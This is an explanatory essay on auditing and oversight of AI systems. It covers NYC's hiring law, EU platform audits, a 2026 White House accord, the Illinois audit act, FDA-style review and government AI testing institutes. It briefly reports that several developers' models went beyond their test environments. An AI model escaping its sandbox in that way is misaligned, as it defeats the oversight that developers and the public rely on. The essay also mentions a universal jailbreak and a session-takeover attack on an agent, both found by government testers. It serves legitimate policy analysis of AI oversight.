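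In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted.

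Unlike the engineering colleges in Gujarat, none of these studies repeated the auditors' calculations, so they cannot show whether the auditors were honest. The New York scheme failed at an earlier stage, because an employer could decide that the law did not apply, hire no auditor and run little risk of being caught. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common pool would not have solved this. New York had no list of the employers that used these tools, whereas the regulator in Gujarat knew which plants had to have an audit.

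### Large platforms in the European Union

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services rely heavily on AI to recommend and moderate content, although the law covers the whole service. The European Commission publishes the list of companies above this threshold, so a platform cannot quietly exempt itself as a New York employer can.

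Article 37 requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The conflict rules are detailed:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

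The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has one month to explain how it will make them or why it will not. The audit report becomes public, with confidential parts removed.

Platforms still choose their own auditors, and the large accounting firms quickly became prominent in this market. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, Ernst & Young audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and X hired FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm.

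A few months before those reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that if traditional auditors took over this work, they might replace ambitious methods from research with standard checks, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

The law leaves room for this because its requirements are very broad. Platforms must "diligently" identify the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health, among other things, and the auditor must judge whether they did. Terzis and colleagues point out that the law prescribes no method for assessing complex, changing algorithms. To find out whether a video feed distorts an election campaign, an auditor could run experiments with test accounts to see what the feed recommends to different voters. It would be easier to check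 that the platform has a written procedure for election risks, that a named manager is responsible, and that the yearly review took place. Accounting firms have long experience with such checks, and could reach a positive conclusion without learning much about the feed.

The warning was a forecast based on the legal texts, the services that audit firms advertised and companies' submissions to public consultations. The firms hired for the first round were the kind it predicted, but that does not show that their audits were narrow. Standard checks also have advantages, since other people can repeat them and compare the results from year to year. The danger is that readers will mistake a report on procedures for a report on the algorithm's effects.

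The Digital Services Act supplements hired auditors with independent researchers, who can apply for access to a platform's data to study a particular risk. If the authorities approve the project, the platform must provide the data or an effective alternative. These researchers do not depend on the platform for fees. Because they choose their own subjects, they may find a serious fault that an auditor missed, but they cannot give a yearly opinion on the whole service.

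### The White House accord

In the United States, frontier developers have so far made their main commitment to outside audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The signatories, as listed in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), were:

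- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control in the two-page accord. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The passage about break-ins came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that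 their models had gone beyond their test environments.

The structure resembles the one Sarbanes-Oxley created for company accounts. An important difference is that under Sarbanes-Oxley, the board's committee appoints the auditor. Mascellino's summary describes the accord's committee as overseeing the auditor's reports but doesn't mention who appoints the auditor.

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also broad. A company could presumably hire either an evaluator who only tests its model for dangerous abilities or an auditor who only reviews its procedures.

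The September text gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
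| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company may also hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them would later be reviewing its own work, as Andersen did at Enron. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting, does not name an auditor for any of the six companies.

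Avani Desai (2026) describes the accord's main omissions in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualification rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

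### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Legislators largely modelled the bill on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires such audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure by developers to verification by others.

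Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "large frontier developer" must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

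The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds for its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents, but the developer decides what to say about each one. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promises little would pass more easily than one that promises a lot, although the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

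The Act requires auditors to show that they are competent, including that they have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors have few. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The Act does not explicitly ban auditors from selling the developer other services, and it has no rule on rotating auditors. Courts may have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest".

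The law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. To protect trade secrets or security, however, the developer may make the auditor read material on its premises and forbid the auditor to take notes, copy anything or keep records. These precautions are understandable for material that could help someone steal a model, but they would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later, in the way the PCAOB uses an accounting firm's working papers to check its audits.

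The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, describe the methods and evidence, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. They may ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

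If a developer fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. It has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and nobody is responsible for inspecting the auditors. The Act therefore makes it riskier for a developer to go without an audit, but does little to deter auditors from being lenient.

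California has passed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them, and Virginia is studying a licence for them, so other states may supply some of what Illinois left out. The Illinois law also lets a developer comply with a federal scheme instead, if that scheme requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code of practice

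Europe approaches frontier models mainly through testing. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that could pose risks across the EU.

A developer that signs this chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must be experts in the risk concerned, be skilled at testing models, and protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds nobody suitable. The exception for failed searches is realistic, since few people have these skills, but the developer runs the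 search and judges the candidates.

In the three-level scheme, the code's outside evaluation is part of a model audit, while Illinois requires a governance audit. An outside evaluator under the code might discover that a model can help someone build a weapon, but would not normally learn whether managers ignored an earlier warning. An Illinois auditor might find the ignored warning without testing the model. A company subject to both would get something closer to a full examination if each auditor could see the other's results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only this chapter and Meta declined to sign.

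### A certificate for AI agents

Accountants have also begun to sell assurance about AI, though no law requires it. In 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint service with AIUC, a startup that combines standards for AI agents with insurance. The service pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how a technology company protects its customers' data, with a certificate called AIUC-1. The certificate involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Desai calls this a promising step but warns that better methods do not help if the assessors lack independence.

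The quarterly tests help because a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, so an annual certificate can soon be out of date. The seller pays for the certificate, but has to persuade a buyer who would suffer from a lenient one. For example, a business deciding whether to let an agent handle its refunds wants to know if the agent will make costly mistakes. New York employers have no such buyer to persuade, because the people harmed by a biased hiring tool are job applicants, who rarely know about the tool and cannot take their business elsewhere.

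This makes AIUC-1 better suited to product failures than to the dangers that most concern legislators. If an agent sends out wrong refunds, its buyer bears much of the loss and will demand better evidence next time. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to pay for an audit of that risk.

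### First steps, or a substitute for rules?

Supporters can defend the voluntary audits as a first step. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is intended to balance regulation with room for innovation, including work on safety. A company can start an audit in weeks, while a law takes years, and early audits could show legislators which criteria are workable. The December deadlines are some evidence for this view, because the earlier promises had no dates.

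Critics doubt that the next step will follow. Trump called the accord "morally binding", said that the companies should police themselves and has resisted calls for new AI safety rules. When the accord was signed, Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted its principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

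New York's law was binding, defined independence and set daily fines, yet most employers in the 2024 count posted no audit. A legal duty accomplishes little if nobody checks who has ignored it. That is less of a danger with frontier developers, because they are few and well known. Outsiders will easily notice whether Anthropic or Meta has hired an auditor by 31 December, but will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor examined the right things.

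Much of that will depend on the contracts. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules or minimum access, so each company can agree on these with its chosen auditor in the engagement letter, along with the scope and fee. If the companies published those letters, outsiders could at least compare what each auditor had agreed to examine.

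## What can a government agency do that a hired auditor cannot?

A hired auditor can examine only what its contract with the company covers. A law can give a government agency the power to demand evidence from a company and to keep a product off the market until the agency approves it. People who want governments to approve AI systems often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new drugs.

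### How the FDA approves a drug

The FDA does not test new drugs itself. The company that develops a drug, which the agency calls the sponsor, runs the studies and pays for them. The agency advises on the design of the studies and then checks the results. The FDA describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to try it on people. The trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts them on hold.
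2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, usually 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose and see the common side effects.
3. In phase 2, between a few dozen and about 300 patients take it, so that researchers can see whether it works. Afterwards the FDA and the sponsor try to agree on how to run the large trials.
4. In phase 3, several hundred to about 3,000 people take the drug. Researchers compare doses, groups of patients and combinations with other drugs.
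5. The sponsor applies to sell the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit for review. If it is, a team examines the evidence and the proposed label, and inspectors visit the factories.
6. The reviewers approve the drug or send a "complete response letter", which explains why they cannot approve it yet.
7. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and may require further studies or new warnings.

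A sponsor that receives a complete response letter may have to run more trials, and it can appeal, according to Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. Biotility also stresses that nobody can know everything about a drug's safety when it is approved. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case, so the agency has to keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

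### Evidence, refusal and recall

An accountant who cannot get enough evidence issues a disclaimer, and the client stays in business. A drug agency can keep a drug off the market if evidence is missing, because the company must prove that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. The agency receives data on individual patients and can redo the company's calculations. Its inspectors can enter a factory, and a manufacturer that refuses them entry commits an offence.

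The power to refuse mattered most with thalidomide. In 1960 an American company applied to sell this sedative, which was already sold in West Germany. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept sending it back as incomplete until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

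Government agencies cannot always order a recall. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and some other products, but for most drugs it has to ask the maker. Makers usually agree, because the agency can withdraw the drug's approval or ask a court to have the stock seized.

A legislature can require companies to give private auditors access, as the EU's Digital Services Act and the Illinois act do. But if a company refuses, the auditor has to turn to a regulator or a court. A hired auditor also cannot keep a product off the market on its own authority.

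### Who pays the reviewers

In recent years, fees from drug companies have covered about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on human drugs. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* explains that Congress first authorised these fees in 1992 so that the agency could hire more reviewers and finish reviews sooner. The fee total for the 2026 financial year was $1.43 billion before adjustments, according to the Federal Register.

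This resembles accounting, where the company under audit pays, except that a sponsor cannot take its application to a more lenient reviewer and owes the fee whatever the decision. The chance of losing the client for being strict (p in the earlier calculation of an auditor's incentives) is therefore zero.

The industry instead has influence as a group. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, many of them deadlines for reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The current programme expires on 30 September 2027, and BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, reports that talks on the next one have begun. BIO argues that the fees add to public money without replacing it and change no safety standard. The fees do leave the legal standard unchanged,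 but an agency that would lose most of the money for its reviewers' pay if a renewal failed has a strong reason to review products fast enough to satisfy the industry.

### Delay and haste

A drug agency can approve a bad drug or take too long to approve a good one. Journalists can find people injured by a dangerous drug, but patients who died waiting for a good one may never have heard of it. An agency that fears criticism will therefore tend to be slow.

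Delay can do a lot of harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the first two user-fee programmes saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs from that period that makers later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, so on these figures the faster reviews did more good than harm.

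*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, looked for signs that reviewers had rushed to meet deadlines. The deadlines had led reviewers to approve many drugs in the last weeks before a decision was due. The paper compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
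|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because makers withdraw few drugs, so a handful of cases can change the result substantially. FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that correcting them made the association statistically insignificant. Carpenter's team revised its data and defended a weaker version of the finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller study in the *American Journal of Political Science* that again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

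Neither study was an experiment. Reviewers may leave the hardest cases until last, and those drugs could have been riskier no matter how long the review took. Even so, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about fixed deadlines. It is also compatible with Philipson's result, because faster reviews could save many lives overall even if the rush before a deadline causes some avoidable harm.

Whether extra review time is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers are likely to find. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for more review would lead to 500 deaths. If that review might catch a fault that would kill 4,000 people, the delay saves more lives than it loses on average only when the chance of catching the fault is above 12.5%, because 12.5% of 4,000 is 500. An AI model that could help someone cause a catastrophe would justify a delay at a much lower chance, if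 the reviewers had tests that could reveal the danger.

### The "FDA for algorithms" proposal

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a US agency that would classify algorithms by how dangerous they are, set standards for them, and require proof of safety and effectiveness before the riskiest go on sale. Tutt thought lawsuits and criminal law would come too late, and wanted the agency to be expert and politically independent.

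Drug review is easier to apply to some AI systems than to others. A sponsor asks the FDA to approve a fixed substance for a stated illness. Software that reads mammograms fits this pattern, and the FDA already reviews it as a medical device. A general-purpose model has no single use and no agreed measure of success, and its developer may change it many times a year. An agency would have to decide how large a change requires a new review.

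Time is a greater obstacle. A standard review of a wholly new drug takes about a year, counting the 60-day check and the ten months the FDA allows after it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model spent a year in review, a comparable open one could be available before the review ended. The delay would then protect the public only if the agency, or its counterparts abroad, could hold back open models too.

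Government review need not be slow, however. FDA staff follow a drug through its trials instead of waiting for the final application, and AI reviewers could likewise study early versions of a model during training. They could also run a short set of tests for the most serious dangers before release and leave other questions until afterwards. Monitoring after release would matter because, as with drugs, earlier tests can miss rare problems. A model that behaves dangerously once in 10,000 conversations would probably pass a test of 3,000, but at 30 million conversations a day it would do so about 3,000 times daily.

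### Government testers in Britain and the United States

No government runs an approval system of this kind for frontier models. Britain and the United States instead have testing bodies that depend on developers' cooperation.

The British institute, founded in 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff examine whether models could help someone hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. They have also run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people. Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects) and published the result.

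Government testers have sometimes had access that goes well beyond sending queries. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported giving the British testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. The British testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American testers found an attack that took over a user's session with one of OpenAI's agents about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

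Those findings show that government staff can find faults that a leading developer missed. However, the staff tested models rather than carrying out a full audit, and OpenAI chose what access to give them and published its own account of the results.

The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The FDA's base figure for drug fees is more than 140 times CAISSI's budget. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

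With so little money, CAISSI has turned to industry for some of its tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test from Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Scale has the relevant skills, but Meta, which develops frontier models, bought almost half of the company in 2025. A public body that uses tests from industry can therefore end up with the conflicts of interest it is meant to avoid.

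In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A law would make it harder for an administration to close the centre or change its purpose.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump gave the federal government a larger role in testing AI on 2 June 2026 by signing the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, which deals mainly with hacking, tells several agencies to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

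Under Trump's AI executive order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence or approval. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

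The 30-day window puts testers under the kind of time pressure that Carpenter and colleagues studied, but gives them less authority than FDA reviewers have. Reviewers can still reject a drug when their deadline arrives, whereas the developer decides whether to proceed once the 30 days run out. In this respect the order is closer to the drug law of 1960 than to the present one, though even the 1960 law let the agency object.

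The government has had more influence in practice than the text of the order suggests. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. If both accounts are right, developers face pressure without the legal standard, written reasons and appeal that make an FDA decision contestable.

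The agencies had 60 days to design the framework for this voluntary access. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Some details emerged after officials met leading technology companies on 4 August. The plan leaves out cheaper open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

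The day before, 28 organisations had asked the president to publish it. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and the first to sign was ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI safeguards. In their letter, they accepted that some parts may need to stay confidential, but argued that the public should know the standards and how the process works. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest developers could entrench those developers and lead to capture. Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

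The complaint is reasonable. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test and an attacker could learn from it. The rules for entering and leaving a review reveal much less to an attacker. The FDA, for example, publishes guidance on the evidence it expects while keeping companies' trade secrets confidential.

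### Evaluation powers in the European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a Europe-wide risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientific advisers.

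The Office can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than Illinois can seek. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

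The appointed experts bring private-sector skills, but a public body chooses them, much as in the Gujarat trial. A developer might still offer them other work, so the Office has to check them for conflicts of interest before appointing them.

Even so, a developer can release a model in Europe without the Office's permission, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. The Office evaluates models when it has a reason to, not routinely.

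| Body | Can it demand evidence or access? | Can it stop a release? | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for new drugs | Yes | Yes, since approval comes first | Industry fees and public funds |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Public funds, about $80 million a year |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | No | Public funds, $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal | Public funds |

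### Hiring people who could work for the developers

An agency's legal powers are of little use without staff who can interpret what a company hands over. People who can test a frontier model could usually earn far more building one. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year with equipment and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 20 people. Defense One reports that the US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025 to recruit technical talent, had hired only ten people by late May 2026.

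The British institute shows that a government can partly overcome this disadvantage. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting leading technical staff despite lower salaries, and with finding dozens of weaknesses before models were released. Access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy presumably help attract these staff. Recruitment therefore depends on the developers too, because the institute would have less to offer candidates if it lost that access.

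Even with more money and better staff, a government agency would still face the scientific problem of building evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls "notoriously difficult". An agency can demand more evidence than a hired auditor, but it needs the same science to interpret that evidence.

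### Testing another country's models

National agencies face a further difficulty with AI because a few American companies build many of the most capable models, which people use everywhere. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An American official explained the policy to Politico: "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.

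The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there. The EU has gone part of the way, with access rights backed by fines. Such laws depend on how much developers value the market, so a small country risks a developer choosing not to sell there.

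Other governments may also distrust an agency's results, as Mökander and colleagues warned. Drug regulation suggests that governments accept each other's narrow findings more readily than each other's decisions. US and European regulators largely accept each other's factory inspections, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Similarly, a British report that a certain jailbreak works is useful in any country because other testers can try it, but the US and Chinese governments would be less likely to accept a British decision that a model is safe enough to sell.

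The British government now wants wider agreement on such checks. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to verify how developers manage risks, and might work inside the laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This was one of four principles he offered for talks during Britain's coming G20 presidency. He did not say what legal powers the experts would have.

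### Can an agency under the White House be independent?

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that no current proposal for a federal AI regulator could make it independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. Gadinis reads the decision to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. On that reading, the president could dismiss the head of any AI agency at will, including the head of the office that Senate majority leader John Thune wants to give the power to block releases. Gadinis would rather have an independent board write the standards and private auditors check compliance.

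CAISSI's recent history supports the worry. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and it may, but that would not make the centre more independent.

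The FDA is a counterexample to the broader claim, because the president has long been able to fire its commissioner and it still refuses drugs that powerful companies want to sell. Politicians do sometimes interfere, as in 2011, when the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription and the health secretary overruled it. But the agency's scientists had put their reasons on record, and in 2013 a federal judge ordered the change and called the secretary's decision politically motivated. The FDA's independence depends less on its commissioner's job security than on a legal standard of proof, written reasons and the right to challenge decisions in court.

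The June order provides none of these safeguards for AI, and it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Gadinis's objection is therefore strong against the present American system, but weaker against an agency that publishes its criteria and must by law explain its decisions. The British institute sits inside a ministry, so it is no more independent in law than CAISSI, but it has kept publishing.

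Supporters of a public agency can reply that some work needs the state, even if its independence is imperfect. Only a state can compel access. It could use that power on behalf of private auditors, as Illinois will, but a public authority must still enforce the demand. A state is also the only body with a large store of secret information about threats. The NSA may know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and which American systems still have them. A test built on that knowledge could show whether a model would make a real attack easier, while a private auditor would have to rely on public examples. The government could give private experts security clearances, but it would choose the experts and control what they saw.

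This reply is persuasive for hacking and weapons. It has little bearing on an audit of a hiring tool, where the relevant evidence is in employers' records, or on a review of how a developer's managers handle warnings. Secrecy also makes political control harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell a good result from one that officials have softened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes changes to the June order, objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". One remedy would be to show the classified results to people with clearance who do not work for the White House, such as members of a congressional intelligence committee.

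## Can an industry audit itself through a body it funds?

Mökander and colleagues advised technology companies to set up and fund an independent body to audit them. Other industries have done this after an accident or scandal, usually to restore public trust and keep the government from stepping in. Some of these bodies have real power over their members, and others have very little.

### The British Safety Council

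The British Safety Council, the example Mökander and colleagues chose, is a poor guide to how an industry body works. James Tye, a safety campaigner, founded it in 1957 to reduce accidents at work. It is a registered charity with a board of trustees and no shareholders. Its members, employers from many industries, pay subscriptions, and it also sells training, qualifications and audits.

Employers request and pay for the Council's best-known audit, the Five Star audit. The auditors read the employer's safety documents, interview people at every level and watch the work. They score the employer against the Council's own model of good practice and award up to five stars. Employers with five stars can compete for a further prize, the Sword of Honour. Employers that score poorly get a list of improvements and can keep the result private. The power to punish unsafe employers belongs to the Health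 and Safety Executive, a government agency whose inspectors can enter a site, stop dangerous work and prosecute.

The Council is legally a nonprofit, and its audits work like an accounting firm's, since the client chooses and pays the auditor. It is not really an industry body, because no single industry controls it and it has no rules that employers must obey. Three bodies that American industries created to police their own members provide better evidence.

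### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it and pays dues.

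About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other companies. For about two weeks, the team watches crews operate the reactor, carry out repairs and respond to simulated emergencies. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and then INPO's leaders present the results to the company's chief executive. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

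INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the pressure this creates. An executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know that another serious accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry.

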